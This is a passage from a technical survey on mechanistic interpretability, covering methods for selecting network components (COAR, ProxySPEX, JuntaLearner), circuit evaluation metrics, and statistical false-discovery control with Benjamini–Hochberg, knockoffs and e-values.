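Shah and colleagues then used the scores to choose sets of components to remove. In an image classifier with 22,720 filters, they selected eight that scored much higher for pictures of chain-link fences than for other pictures. Removing those eight lowered accuracy on the fence class from 66% to 20% but preserved overall accuracy. Another model's training images had been altered so that a blue square would trigger the label "airplane". Removing 25 components from that model raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. As with any successful edit, these results do not show that the sets are complete.

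COAR measures components in many contexts, but it still gives each one a single number. Under the OR rule, with 5% of components removed, each of the two components gets a coefficient of about 0.05, although removing both lowers the score by 1. In 100,000 such runs, a given pair is removed together about 250 times and a given triple about 12 times. Removing half the components would make these combinations common, but would often damage the model badly.

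Using the lasso instead of least squares helps when there are fewer runs than components. If only a few components matter, the number of runs the lasso needs grows roughly with the number of relevant components times the logarithm of the number of candidate components.

With many runs, the lasso does little more than apply a cutoff to the marginal scores. Independent switches are nearly uncorrelated in a large sample, so the penalty moves every marginal score toward zero by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. The order of the remaining components doesn't change, so a component that acts only through interactions can still be left out.

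### Recovering a few strong interactions

Adding every pair to the regression is feasible for a hundred heads, but not for thousands of components or for interactions of higher order. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues developed, assumes that only a few interactions are strong and that these tend to come with strong lower-order terms. An example of such a hierarchy is

f = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>,

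where a search can find x<sub>1</sub> first, then the pair, then the triple. ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Run the model with many random subsets of its components in place.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are many small decision trees, each fitted to what the earlier ones leave unexplained.
3. Convert the trees exactly into a Fourier expansion, with one coefficient for each group of components, and keep the largest coefficients.
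4. If it improves predictions on held-out runs, re-estimate those coefficients by regression.

A tree represents an interaction when it splits on one component and then on another within a branch. The trees only approximate the network, but they take much less compute to evaluate and their interactions are easy to extract. An integer program, a form of exact optimization, then finds the set of a given size that the expansion predicts will score highest.

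To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest. But they masked words and image patches in these tests, not attention heads, so it is still unknown whether interactions between components are equally hierarchical.

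The method can fail without a hierarchy. Under XOR, splitting on either component alone doesn't change the average score, so a tree that chooses one split at a time has no signal leading it to the pair. Butler and colleagues found that the trees performed poorly in simulations with ten random five-way interactions and no lower-order terms.

Their experiment on attention heads used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and multiple-choice questions about US history. They chose three consecutive layers, which contain 96 heads, and measured accuracy on 120 questions for each of 5,000 random subsets of those heads. Each measurement took about 1.7 seconds, so collecting the data took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They fitted both ProxySPEX and the lasso to these data, used each to choose which heads to keep, and tested the selections on 111 other questions. They repeated this for early, middle and late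 layers.

The sets that ProxySPEX chose gave higher test accuracy than the lasso's at every level of pruning. At each level, they also beat the best of the 5,000 random subsets of the same size that Butler and colleagues tried. Both methods had the same data, so the advantage over the lasso must come from how ProxySPEX modeled it. But one test question changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, so small differences could be due to chance. The task was to find heads the model can do without, which is easier than identifying every head that contributes.

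Interactions accounted for more of the fitted function in the later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. These heads cannot take one another's output as input, so their interactions must come from how later computation combines their outputs.

### Learning the set by gradient descent

The last strategy uses training to choose the components. Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 passes the clean activation along the edge, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the activation from the altered prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together so that the output stays close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes as many weights as possible to 0. The compute required depends on the number of training steps, not on the number of pairs of edges.

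Like the lasso, this approach does not reveal redundancy. If two edges are interchangeable, the penalty should tend to remove one of them, and which one may depend on the random seed.

Matryoshka attribution (Arora et al., 2026) is a more recent learned method. It also trains by keeping a set of components and patching the rest. It produces a ranking of components from which researchers can take circuits of different sizes.

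JuntaLearner patches the selected set itself. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, designed it to find sets whose removal does the most damage. Every candidate has an adjustable number that controls how likely the method is to select it, and each training step does the following:

1. Add random noise to these numbers and select the k candidates with the highest totals. Repeat this to draw several sets.
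2. Patch each set with activations from the altered prompts and measure how far the behavior's score falls.
3. Use gradients to make the candidates in the more damaging sets more likely to be selected.

Each candidate is either in the set or not, so the choice of a set has no useful gradient. The backward pass uses a smooth approximation of the choice instead. After training, JuntaLearner ranks the candidates by their recorded gradients, after limiting the influence of any single training step.

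The set size k shrinks during training. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the default sizes are 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7. Large sets can reveal components that matter only together. If all heads are equally likely to be selected, a set of 142 contains a given pair about 1.9% of the time, compared with 0.004% for a set of 7. The smaller sets used later help separate the important heads from those that were merely selected alongside them.

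JuntaLearner can also block self-repair by holding some components downstream of the patched set at their clean values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these pinned components witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. In the IOI circuit, removing the group of backup name movers has an effect of 0.74, compared with 0.14 for the name movers. Averaging over different choices of pinned components reverses the order, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

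### Kill, faithfulness and net

To compare rankings, Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the top ℓ heads as a circuit and measure three things. Circuit faithfulness has its usual meaning here. *Kill* is the share of the damage from patching all candidate heads that a researcher gets by patching only the circuit:

kill = [Y(intact) − Y(circuit patched)] / [Y(intact) − Y(all heads patched)].

*Net* subtracts the damage that the same patch does to other tasks:

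net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task).

For example, suppose a circuit has a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0 on four others. The −0.2 is an improvement and counts as 0, so it cannot offset damage to another task. The average damage to the others is therefore 0.1, and net is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues cap each measure at 1 and average it over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks each. The table compares signed and magnitude rankings and includes the gradient methods EAP and EAP-IG, applied to heads.

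| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default for each model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Single-head patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Single-head patching, magnitude | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
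| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| EAP, magnitude | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| EAP-IG, magnitude | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The first three score columns are averages over the 15 combinations of model and task. The last gives the lowest net score among them.

### Why signed rankings do better here

Signed rankings beat magnitude rankings on all three averages, whether the scores came from exact patching, EAP or EAP-IG. With exact patching, ignoring the sign lowers kill from 0.64 to 0.56. This drop is much larger than the difference between signed patching and JuntaLearner's default.

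Part of this advantage comes from how the measures are defined. In the IOI experiments described earlier, patching head 10.7 raised the logit difference by 1.25, while patching all the heads lowered it by 3.68. A magnitude ranking puts head 10.7 first, so its one-head circuit has a kill of −0.34. A signed ranking starts with head 8.6, whose kill is +0.33.

### What the small gap means for marginal scores

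On average, JuntaLearner's default leads signed single-head patching by about 0.01 on kill and net, and the two are level on faithfulness. That lead is uncertain because Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained 572 configurations and chose each model's default by its scores on these same tasks. Selection inflates the tuned results even more, since they use the best configuration for each task and measure. This benchmark therefore gives little reason to think that joint search is better overall than signed, exact marginal scores.

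Interactions may still matter when there is a near-tie. More than half the weight in the kill average goes to circuits of one to five heads, so a ranking can do well by getting its first few heads right. Marginal scores often do this, and a backup that belongs in twentieth place has little effect on the result. The measures also test what a set does, not whether its members are the right ones, so two different sets can score equally well.

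The result doesn't support every marginal score either, because the gradient rankings, which researchers often use to save computation, did worse on average and sometimes much worse.

### Where joint search gains more

JuntaLearner's advantage is clearest on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, where its default version beat every baseline on all three measures, averaged over the five tasks. Training took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching of every head. Exact patching takes longer as the number of heads grows, while JuntaLearner uses a fixed number of training steps. On the two smaller models, exact patching took only seconds to minutes, and JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower.

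Joint search may also find components that are more specific to the task. JuntaLearner's default had a worst net score of 0.21, compared with 0.12 for signed single-head patching, and tuning raised its average net score from 0.48 to 0.54. Signed EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of the five Qwen3 tasks, but had a negative net score on three of them. Its top heads tended to be the same across tasks, so removing them damaged other abilities at least as much as the one under study, which kill alone does not show.

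It is less clear which part of JuntaLearner produces these gains. Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their training runs to estimate the effect of each setting. Shrinking sets did better than single candidates on every measure and model, which the researchers consider the clearest sign that sets matter. But each estimated difference was smaller than its standard deviation, so any one comparison is weak evidence.

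Pinning downstream components, which the default configurations don't do, helped even less. Pinning all the eligible ones lowered the estimated scores on GPT-2 small and Llama, though again by less than one standard deviation. On Qwen3 it lowered kill and faithfulness more clearly and may have improved net. Pinning may have helped so little because a large patched set often contains both a component and its backup, which exposes their joint effect without pinning.

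### Training for removal or for preservation

Matryoshka attribution did better than JuntaLearner's default on faithfulness in eight of the 15 combinations, but worse on kill in 12 and on net in 13. This fits how the two methods train. Matryoshka attribution learns which components to keep when it patches the rest, which is what faithfulness measures, while JuntaLearner learns which components to patch, which is what kill measures. These aims can lead to different circuits where backups exist, because a few primary heads may be enough to preserve a behavior, but switching it off requires removing their backups too.

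The choice of summary statistic can also change which faithfulness curve scores higher. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two curves on Qwen3. One rose with the smallest circuits, while the other stayed at zero until the circuit contained about 1% of the heads and then rose above 1. The later-rising curve had the larger area under the curve, one of the summaries MIB uses, by 1.01 to 0.94, partly because circuits that score higher than the full model increase the area. The early-rising curve had the higher logarithmic average, by 0.76 to 0.59.

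On MIB's own tasks, Matryoshka attribution had higher faithfulness by both the area and the logarithmic average. JuntaLearner was far ahead on kill, net, and MIB's other summary, which penalizes faithfulness above or below 1. The JuntaLearner results come from one training run per task, with no tuning to each task, so they avoid the main bias in the earlier comparison, but they don't show how much the ranking would vary between runs.

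## Controlling false discoveries among selected components

Some components will rank highest even if none of them matters. Whether a researcher scores components one at a time or searches for a whole set, some may be selected by chance. Statisticians limit such errors by controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of selected variables that are irrelevant. To control the FDR when selecting network components, a researcher first has to define "irrelevant".

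### Three meanings of "no effect"

A null hypothesis states that a component has no effect of a particular kind. Selecting a component whose null hypothesis is true is a false discovery. At least three null hypotheses make sense for components:

- No effect alone: removing the component from the intact model doesn't change the average score.
- No effect given the others: removing it doesn't change the average score after the researcher has already removed a stated set of other components.
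- No effect in any context: removing it never changes the score, whichever other components are in place.

The table shows which hypotheses are true for three idealized components. For the backup, the "other" component is its primary. For the early component in a pure chain, the "other" component is the later one that all of its influence passes through.

| Component | No effect alone | No effect once the other is removed | No effect in any context |
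|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | True | False | False |
| Early component in a pure chain | False | True | False |
| Component whose output no later layer uses | True | True | True |

Selecting the backup is a false discovery under the first hypothesis but a correct one under the other two. A component with no effect in any context also has no effect alone, so a list has at most as many false discoveries under the third hypothesis as under the first.

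This relation holds for interventions but not for correlations in recorded activations. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, warn that p-values from marginal tests are in general invalid for testing whether a variable matters given the others. In the earlier example of two features correlated at 0.99, the unused feature correlates with the score at about 0.70. With 100 prompts, a marginal test would almost always select it. Correcting for multiple testing would not help, because the feature really is associated with the score.

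### Testing against a minimum effect

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, so it requires a source of randomness. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the network as deterministic, so the randomness comes from sampling the prompts and, in some designs, the interventions. A p-value for a component therefore concerns the component's average effect over a population of prompts, which the researcher has to specify.

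The simplest test is to measure the effect of removing a component on each of n prompts, then divide the mean effect by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the effects divided by √n. If the mean is more than about two standard errors from zero, the p-value is below 0.05. This formula for the standard error assumes that the prompts are independent, and a thousand prompts made from a few templates contain less information than it implies.

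Testing against exactly zero becomes less useful as the number of prompts grows, because few components in a trained network have an average effect of exactly zero. Suppose a head's average effect is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. Its estimate is typically 0.6 standard errors from zero with 1,000 prompts and 6.3 with 100,000. The effect becomes highly statistically significant, although it is only 0.3% of the IOI logit difference.

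A better null hypothesis is that the average effect is no larger than some minimum δ. The researcher then subtracts δ from the absolute value of the mean before dividing by the standard error. For example, backup head 10.2 has a mean restoration effect of 0.126 over 1,000 prompt pairs. This is 8 standard errors above zero but only 1.6 above 0.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.05 for δ = 0.1. The data are strong evidence that the head has some effect, but only weak evidence that the effect exceeds 0.1.

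Researchers should choose δ based on what they want to do with the list, and they should choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise they can pick a value that a favored component just passes.

### How false discoveries accumulate

Suppose 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have real effects, and a researcher tests every head at the 0.05 level and finds all 26. Each of the other 118 heads has a 5% chance of passing, so on average 5.9 of them do. About 18% of the selected heads are then false discoveries.

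The problem is worse for edges. If 400 of the model's 32,491 edges matter and all 400 pass their tests, about 1,605 of the others also pass at the same 5% error rate. Four fifths of the selected edges are then false discoveries.

A researcher can control either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of selecting even one irrelevant component. The FDR is

FDR = expected value of (false selections / all selections),

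where the ratio counts as zero if the list is empty. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, explain it with a list of 100 discoveries. If a procedure controls the FDR at 10%, we can expect at most about 10 of them to be false. The FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole study, though, so a particular list can contain more.

Family-wise control suits a short list that people will rely on without further checks, while FDR control suits a list of candidates for closer study, where a few errors do little harm.

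### Three corrections applied to eight components

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the level by the number of tests m. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a level q as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kq/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and select the first k components.

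If a researcher tests m components and selects every one with a p-value up to t, at most about mt irrelevant components should be selected. If k components are selected in total, the false share is at most about mt/k. Setting this bound equal to the target share q gives the limit t = kq/m.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works the same way but divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.72 for eight tests. The table shows all three procedures applied to eight p-values at a level of 0.1.

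| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.0046 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | 0.0092 | 0.0250 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.0125 | 0.0138 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0125 | 0.0184 | 0.0500 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.0125 | 0.0230 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.0276 | 0.0750 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.0322 | 0.0875 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.0125 | 0.0368 | 0.1000 |
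| Components kept | | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Yekutieli are valid under any dependence between the p-values. Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to be valid when the p-values are independent or have certain forms of positive dependence, in which a small p-value for one irrelevant component makes small p-values for the others more likely.

Removal effects measured on the same prompts are dependent. A prompt on which the model strongly favors "Mary" might show large positive effects for the name movers and large negative ones for the heads that oppose them. The resulting p-values may not have the positive dependence that Benjamini–Hochberg requires. The method often works reasonably well anyway, but a researcher who wants guaranteed control of the false discovery rate needs Benjamini–Yekutieli. Its divisor grows slowly with the number of tests, to about 5.6 for 144 heads and 11 for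 32,491 edges.

The choice of correction can determine whether a head with a real effect is selected. Suppose a head has an average effect of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.5 over 1,000 prompts, which gives a p-value of about 0.0016. With 144 heads, Bonferroni at the 0.05 level requires a p-value below about 0.00035, so it excludes the head. Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.1 keeps the head as long as at least two others have smaller p-values.

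### Knockoffs

All three corrections need valid p-values, which are hard to compute for conditional hypotheses when there are many correlated variables and the response isn't linear. Knockoffs avoid p-values. Barber and Candès introduced them for the linear model with normally distributed noise and more observations than variables. The method compares each variable with an artificial copy that is known to be irrelevant:

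1. For each variable X<sub>j</sub>, construct a knockoff without looking at the response. The knockoff has the same correlations with all the other variables as X<sub>j</sub> does, but its correlation with X<sub>j</sub> itself is 1 − s<sub>j</sub>, with s<sub>j</sub> as large as possible.
2. Fit a lasso to the originals and knockoffs together, starting with a penalty so large that every coefficient is zero. Lower the penalty, and record its value when each variable first enters the model.
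3. Give each pair a statistic W<sub>j</sub>. Its size is the larger of the two recorded penalties. Its sign is positive if the original entered first and negative if the knockoff did.
4. Select every variable with W<sub>j</sub> of at least T, where T is the smallest value t for which

(1 + number of W<sub>j</sub> ≤ −t) / (number of W<sub>j</sub> ≥ t) ≤ q.

An irrelevant variable and its knockoff are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to enter first, and W<sub>j</sub> is equally likely to be positive or negative. About as many irrelevant variables should therefore have statistics above t as below −t. The researcher can't directly count the irrelevant variables above t, but can estimate their number by counting all the statistics below −t. Barber and Candès call the version with the added 1 knockoff+ and prove that it keeps the FDR at or below q.

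Suppose that at t = 0.5, 14 statistics are at least t and none is −t or lower. The estimated false share is (1 + 0)/14, or 7%, which meets a 10% target. If lowering t to 0.3 adds four originals and one knockoff, the estimate becomes (1 + 1)/18, or 11%, which is too high. If no lower value of t meets the target, the procedure selects those 14 variables.

The method has less power when features are strongly correlated. If two features have a correlation of 0.99 and share the same value of s, the conditions on the knockoffs limit s to 0.02, so each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. The lasso can then hardly distinguish a feature from its knockoff, and the procedure will rarely select even a feature that the model uses. Testing the two features as a group, as described earlier, avoids this loss of power.

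Candès and colleagues later extended the method to any number of variables and any relationship between the variables and the response. This version, model-X knockoffs, requires the researcher to know the joint distribution of the variables, however. For each variable X<sub>j</sub>, the null hypothesis is that the response is independent of X<sub>j</sub> given all the other variables. In a genetic study of Crohn's disease, the method yielded twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the same data.

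When an experimenter controls the variables, their distribution is known exactly. Candès and colleagues give the example of gene knockout experiments. The distribution is also known for random masks on a network's components. Because independent coin flips decide which components are masked, a second set of flips that the researcher records but never applies to the model is a valid set of knockoffs.

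But on a fixed prompt, the null hypothesis for a random mask is that the component has no effect in any context, and this is exactly true of hardly any attention head. If nearly every head has some tiny effect, nearly any list of heads satisfies the FDR target. Basic knockoffs have no minimum effect size, so for masks the guarantee would be valid but almost uninformative.

### A minimum of ten discoveries

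The added 1 in the knockoff+ threshold matters for small circuits. Because it keeps the numerator at 1 or above, knockoff+ selects either nothing or at least 1/q variables. The smallest nonempty selection is 10 variables with a 10% target and 20 with a 5% target.

More data does not change this. The three name movers of the IOI circuit could be selected by themselves only if the target were at least 33%. The full circuit of 26 heads is large enough for a 10% target if at most one knockoff exceeds its original by the threshold.

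Barber and Candès also offer a version without the added 1, which can return a shorter list of variables. It controls a modified rate that adds 1/q to the number of selections in the denominator. At a 10% target, one false discovery in a list of three counts as 1/(3 + 10), or about 8%, although a third of the list is wrong. For very small circuits, one of the p-value corrections is a better choice.

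### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied model-X knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder trained on the third-layer residual stream of Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. From the autoencoder's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, built a knockoff for each, and fitted a penalized logistic regression to predict the label from all 1,024 variables. Each feature's statistic was the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.

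At a 10% target, knockoff+ selected 129 of the 512 features. The threshold implies that at most 11 knockoffs outscored their originals by the margin required for selection. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

The biggest limit on this result is that the null hypothesis concerns the label of the text, not the model's output. A feature can encode sentiment even if no later layer uses it, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected features need not be causally important. Guo and colleagues also note that controlling selection errors in this study does not test the effect of an intervention.

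Preselecting features by activity, without using the labels, does not invalidate the test, but it limits the result to 1.6% of the autoencoder's features. The regression also adjusts only for the other 511 preselected features, so "given the others" means given those 511. A feature can pass because it is correlated with an informative feature that the preselection left out.

The FDR guarantee is doubtful here. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the features. Sparse autoencoder features are zero on most inputs and never negative, while normal variables are almost never exactly zero and are often negative. The feature with the third-highest statistic is active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A feature like that and its normal knockoff are not interchangeable, so an irrelevant feature's statistic need not be equally likely to be positive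 or negative. Enkhbayar describes the guarantee as not assuming normality, but that holds only if the knockoffs have the right distribution. Candès and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the method tolerates an estimated distribution, though it is unclear whether it tolerates a mismatch this large.

Two of the paper's interpretations are also overstated. It treats features with strongly negative statistics as misleading, but irrelevant features should have negative statistics about half the time, and the method depends on this. It also treats unselected features as noise, but failing to select a feature doesn't show that. Of the 383 unselected features, 203 had positive statistics, and two informative features that are near-copies can each fail a test that adjusts for the other.

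The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% adds little evidence, because Enkhbayar measured it on the same sentences used to fit the classifier. The knockoffs are also random, and the study used only one seed, so we don't know how much the list would change with another draw.

*Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) trains a network on the original variables and their knockoffs to select input variables, so its FDR target does not apply to the network's internal components.

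### Error control for edges

*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (CVPR 2026) aims to control the family-wise error rate for edges. It selects edges by combining two thresholds, one for the whole network and one derived from a null hypothesis.

Strict control requires larger measured effects when there are so many candidates. With a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level, an edge in GPT-2 small needs a p-value below 0.0000015, or an effect about 4.8 standard errors from zero. If the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 across 1,000 prompts, the measured effect has to exceed 0.076, compared with 0.031 for a single test. Many edges that matter probably have effects below this threshold. Family-wise control also applies only to the stated null hypothesis, so a circuit selected this way can still contain edges whose effects are real but too small to be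 of interest.

Other methods look for stable scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed that the sign of an edge's EAP-IG score can depend on the sample of prompts. Across ten samples, 9.1% of edges changed sign on the IOI task in GPT-2, and 6.5% did on a multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5. They filter such edges out with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing prompts:

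1. Draw as many prompts as the dataset contains, with replacement, and score every edge.
2. Repeat until there are ten scores per edge, and compute their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. Form the interval μ ± 1.96σ/√10.
4. Keep the edge if the whole interval lies on one side of a fixed threshold.

The interval is too narrow to be a 95% confidence interval for the edge's effect. In a bootstrap, σ already estimates the standard error of the score, so the usual interval would be μ ± 1.96σ. Dividing by √10 gives the uncertainty about the bootstrap average, which shrinks with more resampling even without new prompts. With a threshold of zero and roughly normal scores, an edge with no average effect would pass about 55% of the time instead of 5%. Nikankin and colleagues also do not correct for the number of edges.

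Their procedure is better understood as a filter for unstable scores, with mixed results. On the validation data, it raised the area under the faithfulness curve, which also rewards scoring higher than the full model, in all six combinations of model and task, but it worsened the match with the full model's behavior in four of them. On the test data, Nikankin and colleagues combined it with an exact optimization method for choosing edges, and the area rose in four of the six combinations.

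### Selecting on some prompts and testing on others

A p-value is also misleading if the researcher uses the same prompts to choose a component and to test it. Among 118 heads with no effect, the largest estimated effect is typically about 2.5 standard errors above zero. If the researcher tested that head as though it had been picked in advance, the p-value would be about 0.01.

Data splitting fixes this. The researcher selects components using one set of prompts, by any method, including a joint search or visual inspection, and then tests them on a separate set. Guo and colleagues selected autoencoder features using 7,063 prompts, and for one of their selection methods they applied a Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each task. They measured gradients and the effects of interventions on 1,755 other prompts.

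Splitting also reduces the number of tests. If the first set of prompts selects 26 heads, a Bonferroni correction on the second set divides by 26 instead of 144, which raises the significance threshold for each head from 0.00035 to 0.0019. However, each stage has fewer prompts. This hardly matters for tasks like IOI, because software can generate more, but it can be a serious problem for behaviors with few natural examples. The two sets also need to be truly separate. If both contain the same sentences with different names, the second set mostly repeats the first.

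Other methods select and test on the same data and adjust the p-values for the selection. Candès and colleagues note that these methods depend heavily on a parametric model with normally distributed noise. The hypotheses also change. Each one concerns a coefficient in a model of the selected variables, so what a test means for one component depends on which others the procedure selected.

Testing on held-out prompts evaluates one list of selected components, but a different sample might have produced another list. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping a few equivalent examples can change the circuit a method discovers.

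### Looking at the results repeatedly

Researchers often check an experiment while it is running and stop once the result looks clear. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

Asiaee replaces ordinary confidence intervals with confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every prompt, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true average. The researcher can therefore check the interval at any time and stop for any reason.

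One way to build the intervals is by betting. The method requires scores between 0 and 1 and works separately for each candidate value m of the true average:

1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. After each new score B, multiply the capital by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ is a bet chosen from earlier scores only.
3. Rule out m if the capital ever reaches 20.

If m is the true average, the bet is fair, and the chance that the capital ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. If m is wrong, good bets make the capital grow. For example, if m is 0.90, every score is 0.97 and λ is 0.5, the capital grows by 3.5% per prompt and passes 20 times its starting value after 88 prompts.

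Asiaee tested sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Each set's score was its restoration effect divided by the gap between the clean and altered scores, limited to between 0 and 1. Every set's average score was between 0.959 and 0.972.

| Heads | Average share restored | Prompts to confirm at least 0.90 | Prompts to confirm at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
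| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

A simpler confidence sequence, which uses the range of the scores but not their variance, needed almost 2,000 prompts to confirm 0.90 for the three largest sets and could not confirm it for the other two with that many. Betting therefore makes repeated checking practical when the scores vary little.

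Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 hides negative effects, which matter in circuit research. For example, restoring the negative name mover head 10.7 usually lowers the logit difference, but the limit would turn its negative score into 0, so the head would appear to have no effect. A researcher could avoid this by rescaling a wider range, such as −1 to 2, to the interval from 0 to 1.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to break a claim. A simple average would then overstate how often the claim fails. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by its probability under the original sampling plan divided by its probability under the new one. In tests on a small image classifier, concentrating on likely failures did not speed up confirmation of high scores, and usually slowed it.

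A confidence sequence covers one quantity chosen in advance. For a scan of K components, Asiaee suggests dividing the error probability by K or using a false discovery rate (FDR) method for e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number, such as the capital from a betting test, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The procedure in *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) sorts m e-values from largest to smallest and selects the first k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq) and q is the target FDR. With 144 heads and a 10% target, selecting 26 heads requires each to have an e-value of at least about 55, while selecting only one requires an e-value of at least 1,440.

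E-values suit circuit research because procedures based on them control false discoveries under any dependence between tests, without the extra divisor that Benjamini–Yekutieli uses. Asiaee names this approach as a next step but has not yet tested it on components.

Sometimes even the number of hypotheses depends on the results, for example when a researcher splits a group of components only after the group has passed a test. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend e-value methods to cases where the number of hypotheses depends on the data. They search for patterns in the behavior of generative models, but the same problem arises in searches for components.

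### What FDR control leaves out

FDR control limits false inclusions but not how many relevant components the list omits. For example, a procedure that never selects anything has an FDR of zero.

Collecting more data does not solve the problem for backups. Removing head 10.2 has an effect of 0.05 in the intact model, which rises to 0.31 only without the name movers. If the null hypothesis is that the removal effect in the intact model is at most 0.1, it is true for this head. Including the head would therefore count as a false discovery, and more prompts would only make its exclusion more certain.

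Finding such a head requires testing the conditional hypothesis, with the name movers removed. But each additional context adds tests, so a wider search for backups requires stronger evidence for each one. Testing the interaction of every pair of heads in GPT-2 small involves 10,296 hypotheses, and a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level then requires p-values below 0.000005. Data splitting helps here as well. If conditional co-ablation on one set of prompts yields 20 candidates, tests on new prompts with the name movers removed need correction for only 20 hypotheses, which raises the p-value threshold to 0.0025.

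## Testing whether the selected set is the whole mechanism

A list of components with no false discoveries can still leave out half of the mechanism, so researchers have to test the set as a whole. They use four checks (sufficiency, necessity, completeness and minimality), and each misses errors that another detects.

### Four checks on a set

Let C be the proposed circuit, K any subset of C, and N the set of all candidates. As before, v(S) is the score when only the candidates in S compute normally.

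| Check | Comparison | Error it exposes | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | v(C) with v(N) | An omitted component that C cannot do without | Omitted backups, irrelevant members |
| Necessity | v(N without C) with v(N) | An omitted component that can produce the behavior without C | Irrelevant members, omitted components that work only with C |
| Completeness | v(C without K) with v(N without K), for many K | Omitted backups | Irrelevant members, omitted components whose effects cancel |
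| Minimality | v(C without i) with v(C), for each member i | Irrelevant members | Every kind of omission |

Circuit faithfulness is the usual measure of sufficiency. Under the OR rule, a circuit that contains only A scores 1, the same as the full model, so the test gives no sign that B can also produce the behavior. A necessity test does detect B, because replacing A leaves the score at 1. (The kill score is a graded version of this test.)

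But a necessity test can pass an incomplete set. Under the AND rule, replacing A alone removes the behavior, so A passes the test by itself, even though it cannot produce the behavior without B.

Wang and colleagues introduced the completeness check in their IOI study. It removes the same subset K from the circuit and from the full model, then compares their scores. In the OR example, if K contains only A, the circuit's score falls to 0 while the full model's stays at 1. The check also covers sufficiency, where K is empty and v(C) is compared with v(N), and necessity, where K is all of C and v(∅) is compared with v(N without C).

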